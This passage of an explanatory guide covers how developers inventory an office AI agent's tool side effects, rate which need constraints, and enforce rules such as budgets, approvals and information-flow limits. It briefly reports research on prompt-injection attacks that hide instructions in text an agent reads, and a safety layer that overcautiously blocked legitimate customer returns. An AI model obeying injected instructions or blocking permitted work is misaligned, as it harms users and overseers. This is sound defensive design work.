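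The mail quota is easy to forget because the agent shares it with the web shop, which emails a confirmation for every order. If the agent writes to 1,900 customers about a faulty valve, the shop can send only 100 confirmations that day, even if every email about the valve was correct and useful. Staff attention is a similar shared resource. If each of the 140 staff spends thirty seconds reading an announcement, it takes seventy minutes of the company's working time, which isn't recorded in any log.

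### Going through resources, people and systems

The developer finds most of these entries by going through the list of tools. The developer finds others by asking what the agent could do to each resource, person and system within its reach.

The *resources* are the calendars, tickets, orders and customer records, along with the refund budget and the mail quota. No tool takes the budget or the quota as an argument, so someone who reads only the tools' definitions is likely to miss both.

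The *people* include some the agent never writes to. The colleague on duty works from a queue of unopened tickets, and asking how the agent affects her leads to entry 6. The accountant matches refunds to orders at the end of the month. The agent also affects a colleague whose calendar it reads, though he may never hear of it.

With *systems*, the developer looks for automatic reactions. The calendar emails the guests when an event changes. The ticket system pauses a ticket's deadline as soon as a customer gets a reply, so a comment that only promises an answer takes the ticket off the overdue list. A database may run its own commands when a certain table changes. The tools' definitions may not mention these reactions. The developer can ask the people who administer each system, or call the tool on a copy of the system and compare the copy before and after.

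### Reads that have effects

Leaving reads of the user's own data out of the inventory, or allowing them all, works quite well for one purpose, which is stopping attacks that hide instructions in text an agent will read. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) sorted the 69 tools of a test suite by hand into 44 that only read the user's own data, 24 that write or act on the outside world, and one that fetches web pages and so, as in OpenAI's example, can leak data through the address. Exempting the 44 local reads from a security check did not let more attacks through at the step where they do harm, but exempting the web page tool as well weakened the defence.

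Shavit reasons that when an attacker's instructions make an agent read something, the read does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. That seems right for attacks that use hidden instructions to steal data, but it doesn't cover reads that change something by themselves, like opening the ticket.

The designers of the web faced this problem long ago. The HTTP standard, which governs how browsers and servers communicate, calls some requests "safe", roughly meaning that the client only asks to read. thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes the standard's passage on the side effects that safe requests can still have. Most servers log every request, and the log can fill the disk and crash the server. Selecting an advertisement often charges the advertiser. The standard still counts these requests as safe because the client didn't ask for the side effects and so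 isn't to blame for them. An inventory has a different purpose, because the company wants to know that a query can slow down its shop, whoever is at fault.

Language models don't reliably allow for such effects. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, mentions read receipts, which tell a sender that someone has seen the message, and laboratory tests that use up their only sample. Zhang then tested models on 60 short puzzles with an artificial rule: the agent may read some records and then travel back in time to make a change, but whatever it has read stays true. In one puzzle, a dance troupe's dragon head must be on its van, and there is a 70% chance that it was left behind. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has already seen a photograph of the head in the hall after the van left. Such a photograph is available and will probably show the head there, so looking at it first cuts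 the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

DeepSeek Flash read such a harmful record in 4% of episodes, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28%, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 56% and the older GPT-4o-mini in 72%. All but GPT-4o-mini played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, so the puzzles weren't too hard for them.

One of Zhang's comparisons involves time travel rather than a support desk, but it bears directly on how to use an inventory. Adding a sentence to the rules warning that reading can make some changes impossible removed between a third and a half of the harmful reads by Haiku, Luna and Sonnet. Attaching the same warning to every record brought them down to 3%, 6% and 1%, respectively. Nothing helped GPT-4o-mini. The results suggest stating the effect of opening a ticket in the description of the "read ticket" tool, where the agent sees it each time, rather than giving a general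 instruction to read with care.

### Vocabularies for describing tools

Developers can take some of their categories from existing taxonomies. In August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two taxonomies of agents' tools. According to NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the participants proposed seven ways to sort tools: by function, access, risk, reliability, the form in which the agent uses the tool, how easily others can monitor it, and how much discretion the agent has.

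The first taxonomy sorts tools by function. *Perception* tools, such as a database or a web search, let a model observe its surroundings. *Reasoning* tools, such as calculators and planners, help it think. *Action* tools let it change things, and NIST divides them into logging in, using a computer, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, interaction with people, and interaction with other agents. The taxonomy works well as a checklist, since a developer who sees "interaction with people" on it is less likely to forget that email reaches people. It is less useful for writing entries, because the office agent's database tool counts as perception when it looks up an order and as action when it changes a price.

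The second taxonomy is a grid of three permission levels (read-only, constrained writing and unrestricted writing) and two kinds of environment (trusted and untrusted). NIST puts an agent that writes code in a trusted repository under unrestricted writing in a trusted environment, and browser use under constrained writing in an untrusted one. The grid draws attention to who wrote the text the agent reads, which the table above leaves out. The office agent's calendar is fairly trustworthy, but tickets are less so because anyone with a complaint can write one.

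The other common vocabulary comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic proposed in 2024 for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the program in which the model runs, calls them. The server can attach four hints to each tool:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server leaves it out | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
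| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True | Warn the user first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only. A client that honours the defaults assumes that a tool without hints could do damage. But nothing enforces the hints, and a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Under the protocol, clients should therefore not base decisions on hints from servers they don't trust. In a March blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) advised anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or an isolated environment instead.

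Even accurate hints are too coarse for an inventory. Each applies to a whole tool, so "update event" has the same hints whether the guests are colleagues or strangers. None of the four hints would show that a read-only tool for a closed system can still expose a colleague's hospital appointment. When the maintainers wrote their post, five proposals for additions were open, including one by people at GitHub and OpenAI to label data by sensitivity. The maintainers list no change to the hints in the Model Context Protocol (2026) revision of 28 July.

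The vocabularies also differ on email. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as destructive because the recipients will have read it, although the mailbox only gains a message. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additions, so a developer who takes that literally could mark the same tool as non-destructive. The inventory should record the effect on the recipients as well as on the mailbox, so the choice of word matters less.

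### What tools declare in practice

A developer who uses other people's tools will often find no hints on them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a July census of 98,291 tools on the servers in the protocol's official registry that could be reached over the internet. It found no hints on 26.0% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools and set all four hints on each. Without that publisher, 47.2% had no hints.

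The destructive hint bears most directly on side effects. Servers set it on 65.8% of the tools, but mostly on read-only ones, where it means nothing. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint that applies, and 3.1% are marked as possibly destructive. No hint can indicate whether a tool accepts an idempotency key or offers a status check, information that belongs in an entry's last column. Trofimov and Novikov also catalogue eight kinds of failure that such gaps allow when an agent combines several calls.

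Their census covers servers that run remotely. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, looked at servers that users install on their own machines. Of 400 drawn at random, 195 started. These offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no annotation. The share was 41.5% in a hand-picked set of well-known servers, so studies of such servers can overstate how common annotations are. In the random sample, 72 servers had annotations on all their tools and 122 had none, so it is quick to check whether a server's tools are annotated.

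Even on popular servers, many tools lack annotations. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 servers found by ranking GitHub projects by stars, and only 325 of the 1,856 tools used the annotation field. The share of annotated tools varies too much between samples to generalize from any one of them, but a developer should expect to fill in many entries from scratch.

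Tools also come with a description in ordinary language, which can be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare 19,200 descriptions with the code behind them and found 9.93% inconsistent. Their definition has two parts. A description is inconsistent if the tool's function differs from the one it claims, or if

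Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim,

where Ψ_act is the set of effects the code actually has and Ψ_claim is the set its description discloses. In words, the tool has at least one effect that its description leaves out. Most of the inconsistencies were of the first sort, especially descriptions that promised too much, so the share of tools with hidden side effects must be smaller than 9.93%.

The hidden effects can use up resources, change the system, or leak data. The paper illustrates these three groups with a tool for searching local files by name, which might index the whole disk first, open the folder's permissions to every user, or upload the search terms to a remote server. Another of the paper's examples, a weather tool, also saves the city in the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service. Its developer may have meant no harm, but a company whose staff look up the weather for an unannounced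 site visit could well mind. Descriptions and hints are a useful first draft of an inventory entry, but the agent's developer then has to read the code or try the tool on a copy.

### Channels too general to list

Entry 10, "anything else", has "unknown" in three of its columns. NIST describes code execution as "plausibly unlimited", and a database command, whose footprint is a wildcard on both sides, comes close to that. A browser is similar, because the agent can use it to press any button on any website where it has an account. Conversation with people is similar too, because the agent can cause a payment that none of its own tools could make by asking the accountant to pay an invoice.

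Such channels are a small share of all tools. In Shi and Fu's sample, 5.0% of the tools ran terminal commands and 14.8% gave access to the web. But they appeared in many kinds of servers, and a single one is enough to leave an inventory open-ended. A developer can deal with such a channel in three ways.

The developer could replace the database tool with a few fixed operations, such as looking up an order by its number or changing a delivery address before dispatch. Each would then get an ordinary entry in the inventory. This works best when most of the agent's logged commands are of a few kinds. The drawback is that the agent would need a new tool to answer an unusual question about last year's sales. As a compromise, the developer could let the agent write its own commands but give its account read-only access. The agent could then no longer change the data, though it could still read every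 table or slow down the shop with heavy queries.

**The inventory can list targets instead of actions.** An administrator can list every table in a database, though not every possible command. For each table, the developer can ask what would happen if the agent read it, changed it or emptied it. Forty tables would give 120 questions, many with the same answer. The method also works for file systems, and for a browser if the agent may visit only certain sites. It misses effects that belong to no particular table, such as a heavy load on the server. It helps only partly with people. The developer can list whom the agent may write to and what each of them has the authority to do, which would reveal the accountant's payments, but can't list everything a person might decide to do after reading a message.

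The developer can treat the channel as unlisted by recording that nobody has worked out what it can do. This is better than writing "various effects, probably minor", which would look like the result of an analysis. Later readers can then see which effects someone has examined and where the agent must not rely on the inventory.

The choice can differ between parts of the same channel. Entry 9 separates reading the orders table from every other command because the support desk needs to read the table daily and the effects of reading it are fairly clear. The office agent's developer leaves the rest of the database under entry 10, marked as unlisted.

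## Rating which interactions need a constraint

If a developer constrained every entry in the inventory, for example by making the agent ask someone before each action, the support desk would have to confirm every calendar search and every reply to a customer. The agent would then save the desk little work. The requests would also stop protecting anyone, because people get into the habit of approving them, as OpenAI warns in its Model Spec.

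According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. For a coding study, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake.

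Smaller studies had similar findings. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read such requests carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request showed a command without its effect on the files. An inventory records these effects, so it can help make requests more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

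Even constraints that don't require human approval, such as a spending limit, sometimes stop legitimate work. The developer therefore has to decide which inventory entries are *significant*, meaning important enough to need a constraint.

### Criteria and who should judge them

The European Union's environmental management scheme, EMAS, builds on ISO 14001 but is more specific about significance. *Annex I Environmental Review* (2017), part of the scheme's regulation, requires a firm to consider the potential harm or benefit, how fragile the environment is, the relevant law, and the views of interested parties, including employees. The firm must also consider the size, number, frequency and reversibility of its aspects or impacts. It must publish its criteria, and others must be able to check them and reproduce the results.

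Five criteria cover most of this for an agent, if the developer keeps legal obligations in a separate register:

- **Severity:** how bad the impact would be for those it affects
- **Likelihood:** how often the agent would cause it, which depends partly on how often the agent makes the call
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can restore what the agent changed, and at what cost
- **Reach:** how many people it affects, and whether any are outside the company
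- **Consent:** whether those people agreed to it, which is a separate matter from whether the user asked for it

Consent shouldn't go into a numerical score, because a low likelihood of harm doesn't make up for missing consent. A customer who requested a refund has agreed to receive one, but a colleague may not have agreed to let the agent read their calendar to arrange someone else's meeting. If the raters already gave an announcement a higher severity because it goes to 140 people, a separate score for reach counts those people twice.

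No single person can judge all five. The developer can test reversibility on a copy of the system and estimate likelihood from logs. The accountant knows how much trouble a duplicate refund causes, and the head of support knows what makes customers angry. Staff should have a say about their own calendars. Customers are rarely available, but their past complaints are a rough substitute, and the European Commission (2023) uses complaints this way in its EMAS guide. Two people should rate each entry separately before they discuss it. Otherwise, the more confident one may decide the rating without either noticing that they disagreed.

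Raters need to define the scale in advance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives an example from a car-safety standard in which one level of exposure means "a few times a year" and the next means "once a month or more". An event that happens six times a year could arguably fit either level.

### A scoring example

Suppose the company rates severity, likelihood and irreversibility from 1 to 5, multiplies the three, and writes a constraint for any entry that reaches 30. Severity here includes reach. The raters score three of the office agent's interactions:

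| Interaction | Severity | Likelihood | Irreversibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email someone outside the company | 2 | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| Issue a refund | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Delete the customer table | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

A mistaken email is usually a small embarrassment, but it happens often and nobody can unsend it. A wrong refund happens about once a year and costs the company money, which it can sometimes recover. The agent has never deleted the customer table, though it has the database permissions to do so. A threshold score of 30 puts a constraint on sending email but not on deleting the table.

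The raters' scores are all correct. But an entry with a likelihood of 1 can't score above 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, so no rare event can reach the threshold, however catastrophic. An entry with 3 on every criterion scores 27, which ranks it above the loss of every customer record. The line the agent leaves in an access log has a severity of 1, but it appears constantly and is permanent, so it scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25, the same as deleting the table.

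The company could lower the threshold to 25, but then it would need a constraint for the log entry too. A better fix is to add a rule that an interaction needs a constraint whenever its severity and irreversibility are both at least 4, whatever its likelihood. This rule covers the deletion but not the log entry.

Letting one serious feature decide the rating has precedents. In the Hong Kong template, a single score of 1 was enough to make the joinery's diesel tank significant. In human rights reporting, the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact* defines an impact as severe if its gravity, the number of people affected or the difficulty of putting it right is enough on its own to make it severe.

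The likelihood of an event is more relevant when a constraint against it would obstruct useful work. The support desk never needs to delete the customer table, so taking away that permission has almost no downside, even if a deletion is extremely improbable.

### Why multiplying the scores goes wrong

The 1 to 5 scale is *ordinal*, so its numbers only show order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper points out that multiplying such numbers is meaningless, because they only stand for labels like "minor" and "major".

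Changing the labels shows this. Suppose the company numbers the same five levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, but leaves the other two scales alone and keeps every interaction at the level the raters chose. The email still scores 2 × 4 × 5 = 40, but the refund now scores 8 × 2 × 3 = 48 and the deletion 16 × 1 × 5 = 80, so the email drops from first place to last.

Engineers have multiplied such ratings for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis, a standard way of looking for faults in a design, they multiply a fault's severity by other ratings, including how easily someone would detect it, to get a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that better detection can greatly reduce this number without making the hazard any less severe.

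A *risk matrix* has a similar problem even though it may involve no multiplication. It is a grid that gives a rating such as "medium" to each combination of frequency and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. In an example of Cox's that Krisper retells, one fuel leak releases an ounce five times an hour and another releases ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the weekly leak as the higher risk, but the frequent one releases 52.5 pounds a week.

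Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, let the true risk be their product, and suppose that the two add up to 0.8 for every hazard. The matrix rates a hazard "low" if neither number is above 0.5, and "medium" if one of them is. A hazard with 0.4 on both is low, with a risk of 0.16. A hazard with 0.7 and 0.1 is medium, with a risk of 0.07. Every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so the company would do better by choosing at random. An office agent's inventory probably has some of this pattern, because a company soon stops an agent that does severe damage every week.

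Krisper's remedy is to drop the ratings and estimate real quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty. This works quite well for refunds. If a wrong refund happens about once a year and costs between €500 and €5,000, the accountant can compare that loss with the time a constraint would take. Approving 300 refunds a month at a minute each would take 60 hours a year. The accountant couldn't make that comparison with a score of 24. For the customer table, however, the company has no record of past deletions to estimate from, the same difficulty Lewandowska described with emergencies.

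Where estimates aren't possible, the company can still use ordinal ratings if it only compares them with cut-offs. For example, an entry could be significant if

- severity and irreversibility are both at least 4, or
- severity is at least 2 and likelihood is at least 4.

The deletion meets the first of these conditions, the email meets the second, and the refund and the log entry meet neither. Renumbering the levels wouldn't change the result as long as the cut-offs stayed at the same levels. But a cut-off makes borderline ratings important. The refund has a severity of 4 and an irreversibility of 3. A rater who expects customers to refuse to return the money would raise the irreversibility to 4, and the refund would then need a constraint. The raters therefore have to agree on what counts as undoing an action.

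### Five classes of reversibility

The most detailed attempt to define this for agents comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?* They hold that an agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if three conditions are met:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- The agent can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
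- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An agent that moves a staff meeting and keeps a note of the old time meets all three conditions. A refund leaves a complete record, but the company needs the customer or a bank to send the money back. The agent can delete a comment on a ticket by itself, but the customer may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples in the last column apply the classes to the office agent:

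| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Move a staff meeting |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Add a database table whose removal leaves an empty internal table behind |
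| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access | Ask every time | Issue a refund |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email a customer |

If a call has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. A call that the classifier doesn't recognise goes into R4, which would be the right class for the office agent's unlisted database commands. A company can move some calls into R1 by having its software save a copy first, but a saved copy never lowers the class of a disclosure. If the copy fails, the call goes back to its original class.

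The researchers classified 536 tools on 20 servers with help from AI. They put 333 in R0 (changes nothing), 115 in R4 (irreversible), and the other 88 in the three classes in between. By these labels, which the researchers describe as drafts, more than half of the tools that change something are irreversible.

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. These figures don't measure how often two people would agree, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. They also don't show that half the labels are wrong, since some of the AI's proposals were mistaken.

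Sufi's ratings matched 58 of the 68 labels at the two extremes but only 17 of the 80 in the middle classes. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which lowered the overall match rate. If each class counted in proportion to its share of the 536 tools, the rate would be about 74%. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether a notification that happens to go out with a change counts as disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi's rules don't count such notifications, so a reviewer who does will give higher ratings. A company that uses these classes should decide whether to count them before anyone starts rating, especially for a calendar that emails every guest.

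**Comparison with the tools' own hints.** For 481 of the tools, the researchers could also derive a class from the protocol's hints. This class differed from their label for 118 tools, with the hints giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some of these differences were unavoidable, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. Ten tools with a read-only hint have an R4 label. The comparison doesn't show which class is correct, but for 61 tools, whether the agent has to ask for approval depends on which one is used.

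**Whether undoing works.** In small experiments, Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo changes to files, databases and browser tabs. When an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A merge removed only the agent's change, but it left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since, although the database then looked the same as at the start. At the support desk, if the agent damaged the orders table at ten in the morning and the developer restored last night's backup at noon, the morning's orders would be lost.

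The classes don't reduce the number of approval requests either. The researchers replayed 1,209 ordinary runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule requiring approval before every write and 1,087 for a rule requiring it only for high-severity actions. But in 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, the high-severity rule would have stopped it in nine, the write rule in 18 and their system in all 29. The system would have stopped more than the write rule only because it treats web page requests as possible leaks.

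### Searching for a way back

A program can look for a way to undo a particular call before the agent makes it, instead of giving each tool a class in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. An expert first writes rules for how each tool's effects can be reversed, whether exactly, under some condition, at a cost, or not at all. When an agent proposes a change, the system searches these rules and the current state of the database for a sequence of actions that would undo the change.

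Each step *u* in the sequence π gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the expert's confidence in the rule. A step that only compensates for the change scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, for example, it scores 0.855. The whole sequence scores as much as its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π.

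POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Taking the minimum prevents several easy steps from hiding an impossible one, the way a low likelihood hid the deletion in the scoring example. But *w* and *l* are still the expert's judgements, and POLAR never tests whether the undo sequence works.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved at the airline, by 0.11 to 0.18, but most did worse at the shop, where POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges. These actions have effects outside the system, but customers may legitimately want them. The reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

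Even the airline result doesn't show that the search was useful. In the same series of tests, a version that accepted only exact inverses gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. The airline's rules contain no exact inverses, so the restricted version blocked nearly every change. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than such a blanket veto, and that task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

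### When a correction counts as undoing

A sent email is irreversible for Waghmare and Sufi, and POLAR gives an outgoing message a score of zero. But Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call it compensable because the agent can send a correction. They use four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions don't change the world, such as reading a file. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which includes moving an event to the same time twice.
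- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no affordable compensation, such as a settled payment or the deletion of data without a backup.

The schemes differ on email because they serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes their mind halfway through a task. If a dinner moves outdoors, a second email telling the guests is good enough. Waghmare and Sufi want to know whether anyone can take back what the recipient has learned, and a second email can't do that when a customer list has gone to the wrong address.

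In the scoring example, a rater who thinks of corrections might lower the email's irreversibility from 5 to 3, which reduces its product from 40 to 24 and takes it below the threshold. Splitting the entry would be better, because a correction can fix a wrong appointment time but not a leaked address.

Zhai and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can't lessen the consequences of an action it has already taken. A developer can lessen them only by changing the tools or by having the agent take irreversible steps late in the task. In their simulated tasks, agents that rolled back part of their work after a change of plan scored 3.70 out of 5 for quality when all the tools were read-only or reversible, and 2.92 when only a quarter were.

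### Harm before the undo

A reversible action can still do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Suppose the agent opens a ticket on Friday evening, which removes it from the queue of unopened tickets, and then stops because of an error. Anyone can put the ticket back with one click, but if the customer was reporting that a coffee machine sprays boiling water, somebody may be burned before Monday.

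Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace severity, and Kang and colleagues say that their score doesn't measure whether an action is safe or authorised. For a reversible action, the raters should therefore estimate how much harm it could do before someone notices and corrects it. The inventory's column on who can notice helps with this estimate. All the guests hear about a moved meeting within minutes, but a ticket missing from a queue may go unnoticed. The raters should give the ticket the severity of a burn, even though its status is easy to restore.

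## Writing and enforcing the constraints

After the ratings, the office agent's developer has a short list of entries that need a constraint. It includes emails to people outside the company, the possible deletion of the customer table, and the ticket that drops out of the queue when the agent opens it. The raters might also add refunds, calendar searches that reveal private appointments, and announcements that use up the shop's mail quota.

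An entry such as "a repeated refund may pay twice" describes a danger, but no program can check a refund against it. The developer has to turn it into a condition that a call or series of calls either meets or fails.

### Six kinds of constraint

| Kind | What the inventory shows | Constraint | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A database command can delete the customer table | The agent never deletes or empties a table | That the support desk never needs to |
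| Precondition | A refund repeated after a time-out may pay twice | The agent issues a refund only if the payment record shows no earlier refund for that order | That one refund per order is enough |
| Duty to act | Opening a ticket removes it from the queue of unopened tickets | Within 15 minutes of opening a ticket, the agent assigns it to a colleague or marks it unopened again | How long a customer can wait |
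| Budget | The agent and the web shop share 2,000 email recipients a day | The agent writes to at most 500 recipients a day | How many the shop needs |
| Confirmation | The company may not get a refund back | The accountant approves every refund above €100 | The amount, and who may approve |
| Limit on information flow | Listing events reveals private appointments | Nothing from a private appointment goes into a message to anyone except its owner | Which appointments are private |

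The kinds of constraint differ in what a program must know to check them. A program can usually check a prohibition by looking only at the call. Checking a precondition or a budget requires a record of what has already happened, and checking a duty to act requires a clock, because the agent can violate it by doing nothing. A confirmation is a precondition that only a person can satisfy. Limits on information flow are the hardest to check, because the program has to know where the contents of a message came from.

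### Where the content comes from

The inventory supplies the tool, argument and target for each constraint, but it can't supply the decisions in the last column. For example, it shows that the agent shares its mail quota with the shop. Only someone who knows how many orders the shop receives on a busy day can say that the shop needs enough of that quota for 1,500 recipients.

The rule templates in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) show this division. In the template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]", the definition of a transfer tool is enough to fill the first gap, but whoever sets the policy must supply the limit, such as $500. The templates cover ten families of rules, including time windows, restricted tables and approval by two people, and each comes with a small program that checks it. In the tests built from them, every violating call uses a permitted tool,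 so a list of forbidden tools would catch none of the violations.

A single permission can combine several kinds of constraint. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the example of sending money from a bank account. The agent must first have permission to read the balance, each permission to send covers one call and expires after 30 seconds, and the recipient must not come solely from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read. Someone had to choose the 30-second limit and decide which sources to trust. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source or permits too much.

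The developer can make these decisions easier by showing how much time each option would take. Approving every refund would take the accountant the 60 hours a year estimated earlier. If one in ten refunds in the logs exceeds €100, approving only those would take six hours a year.

Software can also check the finished rules for mistakes, such as two that conflict or one that can never apply. But *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that such an analysis cannot show whether a valid policy captures what the organisation wants. For example, a rule would pass even if somebody had typed €1,000 instead of €100.

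### A derivation that starts from losses

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people could lose rather than from an inventory of what the agent touches. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method common in aviation. Analysts use STPA to look for accidents that arise from interactions within a system, even when every part works as designed. They name the losses they want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to those losses and the actions that could create those hazards, and then write constraints on those actions.

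Doshi and colleagues' example is a calendar agent that can list events, update an event and send email. Its task is to resolve clashes. A user books a medical appointment at noon, when there is already a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the appointment. The derivation has five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects, here the user and the others at the meeting.
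2. Find out what each of them values and invert it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The attendees value timely communication, so late news of a change is a loss.
3. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as including private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. The first requirement is that a notification contains only the event's essential details, and no private reasons for the change unless the user authorises it. The second is that the agent promptly notifies all other attendees after changing an event.
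5. Rewrite the requirements as specifications that a program can check.

The privacy requirement becomes a limit on information flow. An event's details must be kept private from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must exclude anything its recipient isn't allowed to see. The notification requirement obliges the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each update.

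Under a strict reading of "derived", the meeting's new time is itself private because the agent chose it to avoid the medical appointment, so the agent can't tell Bob the new time. Doshi and colleagues allow for steps that release such information, for example after the user confirms, but somebody has to decide where those steps go.

Doshi and colleagues enforce the specifications in four tiers. A *blocklist* stops private data from flowing into an email. A *mustlist* requires the notifications after an update. An *allowlist* lets the agent send the first notification to each attendee without asking whether it is necessary. *Confirmation* leaves ambiguous cases to the user, such as whether to include something private. A program can't apply these tiers unless it can identify private data, so they want the servers that offer tools to label each tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its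 data and how far to trust its output. A label of "unsure" can trigger a confirmation.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an email to an outsider. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and tell the participants. This result covers only the model and sequences within the chosen length, so it doesn't show that a real calendar labels its events correctly. When the paper appeared in January 2026, they had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls.

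Starting from losses led them to the duty to notify attendees, which an inventory could easily miss because an email that the agent never sends touches nothing and so has no entry. But the office agent's inventory shows that the company's calendar already notifies every guest when an event changes. A rule requiring an email to each attendee would notify everyone twice and use up the mail quota. A list of what people value would not reveal either problem. The list of losses also depends on whom the developer consults, and few would think to consult the manager of the web shop about a calendar agent.

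A developer can combine the two by applying STPA's four standard questions to each significant entry. The developer considers what happens if the agent fails to take the action when someone needs it, takes it when it shouldn't, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. The last question helps the developer find failures such as an agent opening a ticket and then crashing.

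*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds if-then constraints for a system that has already entered a hazardous state. For the support desk, one such constraint could be that if a ticket has been open for 20 minutes without an owner, the ticket system returns it to the queue. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA and derived 29 governing principles for the tool from the analysis.

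### A derivation that starts from effect types

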